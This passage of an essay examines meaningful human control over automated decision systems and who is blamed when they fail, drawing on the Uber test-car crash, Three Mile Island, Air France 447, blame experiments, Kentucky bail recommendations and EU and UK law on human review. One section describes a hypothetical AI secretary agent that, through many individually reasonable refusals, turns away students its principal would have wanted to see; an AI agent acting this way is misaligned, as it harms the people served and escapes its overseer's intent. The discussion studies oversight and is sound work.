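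The relevant reasons may belong to a designer, a manager or the legislature instead of the officer, and someone has to decide whose count. Identifying these people also shows who else may be accountable. After the fatal crash of Uber's test car in 2018, the legal process focused on the safety driver. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that Uber had chosen to test unfinished features on public roads, and that Arizona's authorities had allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies. They think both the company and the authorities share some of the responsibility and owe the victim's family and the public an explanation.

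Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that reasons don't always favour one option. Someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist may find that neither is better and that they aren't equally good either. In the benefits office, there may be good reasons both to pay at once and to ask for more documents, and nothing to settle which to do. The software will still produce one answer, and it may apply it to thousands of claims. Kozlovski leaves the solution to later work. Until there is one, the agency could make the choice openly as a policy, so that nobody thinks the data settled it.

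The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to know what it can and can't do, and to appreciate that others may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour. The benefits officer, whose name is on every letter, expects complaints but doesn't know how often flags are wrong or which claims the software handles badly. The analyst knows both but considers the consequences somebody else's job. Each meets only half of the condition, and their combined understanding doesn't satisfy it if they never talk.

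The agency could fix this by giving the officer the error rates and the training to use them, or by making the analyst answer for the threshold. Naming the officer as responsible wouldn't be enough, as Kozlovski stresses, because the officer also needs the means to act on that responsibility.

People who use a system have some duty to check it beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots whose aircraft swerve automatically to avoid a collision. A pilot who could have checked whether the system would let them do their duty, but didn't, may be responsible if it later stops them. But pilots also have to trust engineers, mechanics and inspectors, so one of them may be responsible instead. Similarly, an officer should report a "release" button that doesn't work, but can't be expected to discover that the training data were faulty.

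Both conditions are demanding, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can still pursue bad goals. In that case, there should at least be someone to hold responsible for those goals.

### Answering for agents that act too fast to approve

The officer can at least look at one flag at a time, but AI agents may take hundreds of small steps, none of which looks important. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary, but over a week it turns away a disproportionate number of students because they tend to ask at short notice. The head would never have agreed to that, and no single refusal reveals it. Approving every message would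 defeat the purpose of having the agent, and a later review would come too late for students who needed help that week.

Baum and colleagues propose that the head set a *normative agenda* before the agent starts. The agenda covers the agent's goals, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh and the situations in which it must hand control back to a person. The head then inspects patterns in the agent's work and revises the agenda. This is a fuller version of setting limits in advance, and it makes the head responsible in a sense that Baum and colleagues call *strict moral answerability*. If the agent causes a harm that the head's role required them to guard against, the head must answer to the people affected, even if the head did nothing wrong.

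The head can answer in several ways. They may justify what happened, or admit that the agenda was inadequate but show that they couldn't reasonably have known. They may also show that the agent didn't cause the harm or that preventing it wasn't part of the head's role. If they can do none of these, they can acknowledge the failure and apologise. Blame is appropriate only if the head can neither justify nor excuse what happened. The student is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent declined a particular meeting.

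The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid in the situation, and that they have no such opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues, following Kiener, reply that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough. The head could have guarded against neglecting students in general without foreseeing this particular refusal. The reply is weaker for a kind of harm that nobody had thought of, because nobody had a real opportunity to guard against it.

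If the head set a sensible agenda and the agent failed to follow it, the provider that built the agent must answer too. Baum and colleagues argue that one party's share of responsibility doesn't shrink when another party becomes answerable. They expect that having too many answerable parties will be a more common problem than having too few, and they consider it manageable. It may be harder to manage for a claimant if the agency and the provider each send them to the other.

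Answerability is also weaker than accountability in Bovens's sense, because it doesn't guarantee a forum that can impose consequences. An agency could publish an agenda, keep logs that nobody reads and send every claimant the same explanation. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this risk of "oversight theatre". They also hold that if an agent can't be made properly overseeable, its use should be postponed.

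Their account covers one person in charge of one or more agents, not institutions or agents with several people in charge. In a benefits agency, a minister, a manager and an analyst might each write part of an agent's agenda, which brings back the problem of many hands. Before starting such an agent, the agency would need to decide which official answers for each part and give that official the power to change it.

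## Who gets blamed, and how blame changes decisions

When an organisation has not decided who is responsible for a machine, the person nearest to it often gets the blame for its failures. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, an operator with little control over the technology protects it by taking the blame. Blame can also shift from a person to a machine, and people who expect this may decide differently.

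### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania tried to clear a clogged pipe and accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut itself down and backup pumps started, as designed. But a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away, and valves that someone had left closed after a test two days earlier blocked the backup supply.

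The control room had no indicator for the closed valves and no direct reading of the water level around the core, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted, although nobody has directly attributed a death to the accident.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish points out that managers' failures mattered too. They had chosen not to shut down the reactor to fix the pipe, which had been causing trouble for weeks, and had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and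 money.

### Air France 447

The computers of an Airbus A330 normally prevent any manoeuvre that would make the plane stall, or lose lift from its wings. In 2009, on a flight from Brazil to France, ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The autopilot could not work without their readings, so the pilots had to fly the plane themselves, without the stall protection.

One pilot pulled the nose up, although the way out of a stall is to push it down. Another pushed it down at the same time, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Eventually the plane's angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

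French investigators listed several causes, including the feedback from the aircraft's systems and the pilots' training and responses. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus had known about the icing problem and begun replacing the sensors, though this plane still had the old ones. CNN mentioned the problem and the replacements only in the second half of its story, after reporting that the pilots had lost "cognitive control" of the situation.

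Elish also traces the blame to the rules for certifying autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the failure is attributed to the pilot. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbuses, so they had little practice at taking over, much as Bainbridge had warned.

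Two accidents and a handful of headlines can't show how common moral crumple zones are. Elish gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, which delivered massive overdoses in six accidents in the 1980s. The machine's display wrongly indicated that it had not delivered the dose, so technicians gave it again. The *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake", but its report came nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could not have seen the malfunction. Operators are probably more likely to be blamed when the accident is fresh news and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

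### The Uber test car

Both conditions held on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

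The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted her path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and drivers had occasionally met such pedestrians.

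With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if braking could only make the crash less severe. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking, which might have prevented the collision, according to Volvo's simulations.

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Phone records showed she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at work messages on another (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*, 2023). Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, according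 to Fortune (2019).

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against their complacency, as well as Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's light regulation of testing. The agency doesn't assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

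Other people assigned blame much sooner. According to MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019), headlines at first focused on Uber but within days shifted to the distracted driver. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. News sites and television later replayed video of Vasquez looking down.

In March 2019, the prosecutor Sheila Polk found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Polk, from a neighbouring county, handled the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with the company before. Her one-page letter gives no reasons (Polk, 2019). She wrote that the crash video probably misrepresented what happened, and asked for an expert analysis of what the driver could have seen. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and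 in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### When it is fair to blame the operator

The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that after Uber removed the second employee, a crash was a matter of "when", not "if". Both can be right, because Vasquez and Uber don't have to split a fixed amount of blame.

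A reasonable first test for blame is whether a careful person in the same seat, with the same information, would have prevented the harm. At Three Mile Island, a careful person in place of the operators who switched off the pumps probably would not have, because the instruments showed plenty of water. The Air France pilots are a harder case. Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover, but the warnings contradicted the correct response, and the airline industry had given them little practice in flying by hand.

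Vasquez had a much better chance, so some blame is fair. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. She had been trained and knew how the system worked. Bainbridge's point that people can't watch an uneventful display for more than about half an hour is a weak excuse, since the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and Vasquez had looked away throughout the trip.

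But the NTSB also called long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Uber recorded its drivers on camera but rarely checked the footage. Drivers who pick up a phone are still responsible even if the lapse is predictable, but a company deserves some of the blame if it relies on them never doing so. If Vasquez had been watching the road and had still failed to react in time, Uber's decisions would have been just as bad but much easier to see.

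The benefits officer's position is usually closer to that of the operators at Three Mile Island than to that of the driver in the test car. If the screen shows a large deposit but not the loan agreement that explains it, even a careful officer may stop the payment. It would be fair to blame an officer who had the loan agreement and never opened it, unless having only two minutes per file left no time to do so.

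### How people share out blame

Many things influence blame in real accident cases, from video footage to lawyers. In experiments, researchers can keep the harm the same and change only who was in control. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described imaginary crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. One driver steers, while a backup driver monitors and can override. Either can be a human or a machine. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how much each caused the death, and the results combine the two ratings.

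If the main driver was on a safe course and the backup swerved into the pedestrian, participants put most of the blame on the backup, whether human or machine. If the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup did nothing, both had made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more than the machine:

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Four kinds of two-driver car | 786 | 16.9 points |
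| 2. Cars shared by a human and a machine | 382 | 17.5 points |
| 3. As in study 2, but the choice is between killing one person and killing five | 389 | 3.6 points |
| 4. Story presented as a newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 points |
| 5. As in study 4, with a nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 points |

Participants blamed the machine less than the human every time, but the size of the gap varied. In the representative sample, the machine scored about 66 and the human about 69. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will be too lenient with carmakers, leaving them with too little pressure to improve their designs. A three-point gap seems too small to have that effect by itself, though a real jury would also see the video.

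Having a human present made a larger difference to the machine's score. Participants gave a fully automated car 76 points for failing to avoid the pedestrian, but only 60 when a human backup had also failed to act. Sharing the blame between two drivers doesn't fully explain the drop, because in the first study a machine backed up by another machine scored 68, while one backed up by a human scored 57. Adding a person to a system can therefore protect its maker, even if that person does nothing to make the system safer.

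*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments that varied the human's formal role in stories about a hospital's AI triage tool. In each story, the tool wrongly gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. Participants rated the responsibility of the tool, the nurse operating it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

In the first experiment, with 260 participants, ratings were almost the same whether the nurse had to authorise each decision (in the loop) or only stepped in when necessary (on the loop). Compared with having no human in the loop, either role changed the ratings for the nurse by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect, and the ratings for the IT staff and the board by more than 0.73.

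The public may blame an officer who can only veto a stopped payment before midnight about as much as one who has to approve every stop, even though the two jobs are very different. The approving officer sees every file, at least briefly, while the officer with the veto may never open the file that goes wrong.

The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the tool met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions. When it did not, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible. This effect accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings of the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board, though it is called "pronounced" in the abstract. The nurse's responsibility rating did not change significantly.

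The people doing the work may feel differently. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen listed six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available. Participants had seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all.

Participants with one available action made the best decisions, because the AI had left them the right one. They also felt less responsible when a crash occurred. How responsible participants felt did not differ significantly between those with two, four or six actions. Their ratings of the developer did not change either.

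Faas and colleagues made every action fail in the last emergency, so that everyone experienced at least one crash. Nobody could have prevented that crash, yet participants who had a choice felt more responsible for the outcome than those who had none. An employer could exploit this by offering staff options that make no difference. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which they think should not satisfy legal requirements for oversight.

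The drone study measured how responsible people felt, while the hospital study measured how responsible others held them. Together they suggest that an officer whose only real option is to click "approve" may feel that the decision is the machine's, and so take less care over it, while people outside the office still hold the officer responsible.

### Delegation as a shield

People shift blame by delegating even when no machine is involved. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) ran an experiment in which one player could split money fairly among four people, choose an unfair split that favoured themselves and a second player, or let the second player choose. The other two could then pay to punish. When the first player delegated and the second chose the unfair split, the second received most of the punishment. First players also delegated much more often when punishment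 was possible, so avoiding blame seems to have been a strong motive for delegating.

Delegating a task to a machine can put some distance between people and what they are asking for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, which gave them a reason to lie. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with fewer than a fifth when they could give a machine a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Cheating was less common when they had to write explicit rules for the machine, presumably because they then had to spell out the lie.

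The experiment didn't test whether other people would have blamed the cheats less. But a benefits manager can do something similar by telling an analyst to set the software to "maximise savings". Nobody has ordered anyone to stop honest claims, but the software will stop more of them.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

The best evidence that a recommendation can protect the person who follows it comes from Kentucky's courts. Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions made there between March 2011 and June 2013. After an arrest, a court officer telephoned a judge, who took a few minutes to set the conditions for release. A checklist gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points for the risk of missing court or being arrested again. The officer could tell the judge whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24), but did not give the score.

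In June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for all defendants scored as low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring method. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason, and "flight risk" was enough.

The law called for a large change. About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, in only 32 per cent. A cut-off that matched that practice would have recommended lenient bail only for scores below 4. The legislature set the cut-off at 14, which the predictions did not require, because it wanted more people released.

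Judges could already learn the risk level, so new information doesn't explain why the recommendation had an effect. But a recommendation can also change the consequences of a mistake for the judge. A lenient bail decision looks wrong if the defendant then commits a crime, while keeping the defendant in jail rules out that kind of visible mistake. In Albright's model, the judge therefore weighs the downsides of detaining someone against the expected blame for releasing them.

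For example, suppose money bail leads to detention half the time. The judge counts each detention as a loss of 1, and the blame for a crime after lenient bail as a loss of 5. Money bail then has an expected loss of 0.5, so the judge prefers lenient bail only if the chance of a crime is below 10 per cent. If following a recommendation halves the blame, to 2.5, that threshold rises to 20 per cent. The judge then releases more people without having learned anything new about them.

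Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones before and after the law. Lenient bail in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases, about half the starting level of 31 per cent. The two groups showed no sign of diverging beforehand. Albright excluded offences for which the law also directed police to stop making arrests, since that could have changed the mix of defendants.

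A second comparison looked only at cases close to the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points is almost as risky as one with 14, but only the first got the recommendation. The first also had a better label, "moderate" instead of "high", and was less likely to have a previous felony conviction. Those two differences existed before the law as well, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap between the two sides from the later one:

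| Gap in lenient bail | Before the law | After the law | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between moderate and high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Between low and moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Just above the cut-off, 16 per cent of defendants received lenient bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40 per cent. But the law also required judges to consider risk levels, which some may have ignored before, so part of the increase could come from judges hearing the label for the first time.

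The table's second row helps to measure this. The recommendation was the same for low and moderate risk, so only the label could produce a gap between them. The gap before the law was about 80 per cent of the gap afterwards, which suggests that judges were already using the labels in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 per cent reduces the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is still an increase of 30 to 40 per cent for these marginal cases.

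As a further check, Albright looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a label to see that these people were low risk, yet the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

The study is strong evidence that the recommendation changed decisions without adding information about risk, but weaker evidence of why. Albright didn't measure blame, and judges may have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's wishes or didn't want to give a reason for refusing. Albright also had less than three months of data from before the law, so the estimates of the earlier gaps are imprecise. Protection from blame is still a plausible explanation, and Albright cites reports that New York judges "routinely stated" that they released people only because the law forced them to.

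People may be blamed for departing from a recommendation. After a man released on low bail killed someone, Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. Albright quotes a school therapist who described the same worry about ignoring a high-risk warning: "you're just going to let them go?"

Protecting decision-makers from blame can also serve a good purpose. Kentucky's legislature wanted fewer people in jail, and its recommendation somewhat protected judges from blame for releasing people.

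### When the machine protects the person

Vasquez was convicted of a crime after going along with her machine, whereas Kentucky's judges seem to have expected that following theirs would protect them. This is partly because Vasquez's only job was to catch the machine's mistakes. A judge's job is to make a decision, and following official advice is a recognised way of doing that.

Following the machine seems to give even a backup driver some protection from blame. Estimates from Awad and colleagues' second study imply that a human backup scores about 82 for swerving into a pedestrian the car would have missed, and about 68 for doing nothing while the car hits one. The machine scores about 21 in the first case and 57 in the second, so it shares less of the blame when a driver wrongly overrides it. Some of the difference may also arise because people judge a harmful action more severely than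 a failure to act.

Blame also depends on how visible the error is. Anyone who watches the Tempe video can see a woman in the road and conclude that the driver should have braked. It is harder to say that a judge should have foreseen a crime. If one in ten defendants with a certain score commits an offence after release, a single offence doesn't show that the release was a mistake, and the judge can cite the recommendation.

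The last difference is who describes the event. Early reports on Three Mile Island relied on press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator. Police gave the first official account of the Tempe crash, and the NTSB published its full findings on Uber twenty months later. Judges, by contrast, can explain themselves from the bench. A benefits officer usually can't speak to the press, so the agency's press office will probably decide whether the public hears about the officer's mistake or the faulty bank record.

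People may also overestimate how well a system protects them from blame. The Kentucky study covers judges' decisions but not whether anyone blamed them less afterwards. A manager may accept an officer's explanation that "the system flagged it", but the same explanation may fail completely once a newspaper has interviewed the evicted claimant.

### Why a reviewer defers

Suppose the agency reprimands officers who release a payment that turns out to be fraudulent but never reprimands anyone for following a wrong flag. An officer who is 95 per cent sure a claimant is honest still faces a 5 per cent chance of a reprimand for releasing the payment and none for stopping it. Unless conscience or professional pride outweighs the risk of a reprimand, the officer will stop the payment. More time and better evidence won't change this, because the officer already knows the flag is probably wrong.

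The agency may misread the result. Its officers will make hardly any bad overrides because they rarely override the system at all, but a manager who looks only at reprimands will think they are being careful.

The problem can arise even if the agency considers the two errors equally bad and gives the same reprimand for each. Suppose it discovers 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims that officers release, but only 10 per cent of the honest ones they stop, because few claimants appeal. If *p* is the probability of fraud, an officer risks a reprimand with probability 0.9*p* by releasing the payment and 0.1(1 − *p*) by stopping it. Releasing is safer for the officer only when *p* is below 10 per cent, although the agency would want the payment released whenever *p* is below 50 per cent.

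The agency could correct this by looking for wrongful stops as hard as it looks for fraud, for example by rechecking a random sample of cases where officers followed the flag. Harsher punishment for the few wrongful stops that are discovered would in theory have the same effect, but an officer's career would then depend on which claimants happened to appeal.

Judging officers on what they could have known at the time would also help. An officer who released a payment after seeing a convincing loan agreement made a good decision, even if the agreement later proves to be forged. Stopping a payment without opening the file is a bad decision, even when the claimant turns out to be a fraudster. Judging officers this way requires a record of what they saw and why they acted, and a manager willing to defend a reasonable decision that ended badly.

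Too much blame for following the machine would cause the opposite problem. If officers were nine times as likely to face a reprimand for a wrongful stop as for a wrongful release, releasing any claim with less than a 90 per cent chance of fraud would be safer for them. Officers would then override many correct flags to protect themselves.

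## What the law requires of reviewers, and who pays for harm

An agency can choose whom to reprimand for a wrongly stopped payment, but the law determines what counts as a human decision and whether the claimant gets compensation. Data protection law and the EU's AI Act set rules for involving a person in a decision. Separate rules on negligence, employment and defective products govern who pays if that person misses an error.

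### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation can make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

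Stopping a benefit has significant effects, so whether Article 22 covers an EU benefits agency's decision depends on the word "solely". A literal reading would exclude every decision an officer signs, but regulators don't accept this. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* describes how Europe's data protection authorities wrote in 2018 that oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and how the UK regulator took the same view of rubber-stamping. Their guidance also treats very frequent agreement with the machine as a sign that the decision is in effect automated. Agreement rate is a poor test, as the earlier comparison of two reviewers with the same rate showed.

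In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a low score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the decision was the bank's. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice reasoned that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

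The Court looked at who decides in practice instead of who has formal authority. If an outside company calculates fraud scores and the agency's officers nearly always follow them, the company may legally be the decision-maker, with the duties that go with that role. But the Court gave no figure for how much reliance is too much, so a later court would probably have to examine what the officers did with the files.

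In February 2025, the Court ruled in case C-203/22 on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because the customer couldn't understand it, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. This is the counterfactual explanation discussed earlier, and an agency can choose the one that suits it. The ruling offers some protection against that, because a company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which can then compare the explanation with the model.

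### A looser rule in Britain and a proposal in Brussels

On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and organisations assessing this must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Regulators already objected to people rubber-stamping automated decisions, and the new wording makes that objection part of the law.

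The UK has also reversed its default, so organisations may now generally make significant decisions by machine alone if they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The stricter approach now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, so it still matters for disability benefits. For other decisions, an organisation can move human review from before the decision to after it, and the reviewer then sees only the cases of people who complain.

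The EU may loosen its own rule, Article 22. A proposal that the European Commission published in November 2025 would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that member states had apparently dropped this change from an early compromise text. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed their position in October 2026, but the proposal is not yet law. The existing rules remain fully in force until the Council and Parliament settle a final text, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by the law firm NautaDutilh.

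### Duties under the EU AI Act

Unlike Article 22, which concerns decisions made without a person, the AI Act regulates decisions that involve one. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices and systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit and public benefits. *Article 14* (on the European Commission's website) covers how the developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must design the system. *Article 26* (on the same site) covers how the deployer must use it.

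| | Developer | Deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Follow the instructions for use |
| Reviewers | Enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias | Appoint people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Override | Make it possible to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely | Suspend the system if it may present a risk, and tell the developer and the authorities |
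| Records | Build in automatic logs | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| People affected | No direct duty in these articles | Tell them that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them |

If an agency gives its officers a working "release" button but only two minutes for each file, its system may meet Article 14 while the agency breaches Article 26. But Article 26 doesn't mention time, so a court would have to interpret "necessary support" as including it. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for police and border work.

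Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that the Act requires reviewers to be able to override a system's output, an ability that inspectors can hardly observe. They can check that an agency appointed and trained a reviewer, but a training certificate doesn't show whether that person could recognise a wrong flag. In draft guidelines from 2026, the Commission similarly took the view that adding a person who can't in fact overturn the output doesn't remove a system from the high-risk category.

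The duty concerning automation bias is particularly hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on developers and doesn't adequately address how design and working context cause the bias. The developer has to enable awareness of the bias, but the deployer controls the workload that makes it worse. In Skitka's cockpit experiments, telling people to verify the machine's instructions made no difference, so a warning on the officer's screen may satisfy the rule without doing much to reduce the bias.

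The Commission's *Article 86* gives claimants the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision. It applies if the deployer makes the decision "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output and the claimant considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. An officer's signature on the decision doesn't exempt the agency. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively.

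Most of these requirements do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July 2026, postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. If a type of system is already on the market by the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, though the original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

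Under the same regulation, organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but must support them in learning about it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The separate requirement for competent reviewers of high-risk systems remains.

The amended text at ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* postpones only three sections of the Act. Article 86 is in none of them, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the right to an explanation takes effect. But one of the postponed sections contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A claimant who demands an explanation before December 2027 may therefore be told that no system yet counts as high-risk, and a court would have to decide whether that answer is good enough.

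### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green, who examined 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, doubts that better wording would solve the problem. The documents include 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance and ten documents about two controversial kinds of US risk assessment. Twenty of the 41 restrict "solely" automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

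Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss many of the most disputed systems, because a judge or social worker already has the final say. They also give organisations an incentive to add a nominal reviewer. Policies that rely on human discretion assume that people override automated advice well, which they often don't. Policies that require "meaningful" oversight generally expect reviewers to have authority, understand the system and weigh all the evidence independently. Green replies that reviewers often have the authority already, that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

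Green also argues that a promise of human oversight makes a questionable system easier to adopt and gives its owners someone to blame, which would still be true if reviewers were somewhat better than this. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, provided they used their discretion and saw a list of its known problems. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score unless it changes some sentences, and in those cases the court's worries about errors and fairness remain.

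When an automated system causes harm, the people who supplied or chose it can blame the people who used it. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers' procedures, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detectives could have investigated more carefully, but their leaders chose to give them a system that, by the chief's own admission, was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

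Green would shift the main safeguard from the reviewer to the institution, in two stages. The agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and show by experiment that its staff can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report before the system could be used. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. City departments must report on the intended uses and effects, and the city council votes after a public meeting.

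Whether an agency can justify using an algorithm depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the agency only has to check whether a claimant is old enough for a pension, it can leave most of the work to a reliable system. If it has to judge whether a claimant meant to deceive, Green would leave the decision to people unless experiments show that the algorithm helps. If the algorithm is unreliable, officers should make that judgement without it.

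This puts the burden of proof on the people who want the system, and the tests would catch problems such as a "release" button that nobody uses. But a busy council may approve a technical report as casually as an officer approves a flag. Green's default assumes that human decisions are the safer choice when evidence is lacking. In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, most judges did worse than the algorithm, which is a reason to test the existing human process just as rigorously.

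### What an imperfect reviewer can still offer

One could reply to Green that a reviewer does more than catch errors. A claimant who can speak to an officer gets a hearing, a reason and a decision to appeal against, even if the officer is no better than the software at spotting fraud. People may also have good reasons, unrelated to accuracy, to want a human to answer for a decision that takes away their home.

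A hearing can improve accuracy too, because the claimant brings new evidence. Suppose 30 of 1,000 flags are wrong. An officer who catches 5 per cent of these errors by reading the files will find one or two. If ten of the wrongly flagged claimants then appeal and bring documents, the same officer may correct eight of those, because reading a loan agreement is much easier than suspecting that one exists. Studies in which people check a machine's output on their own don't measure this benefit.

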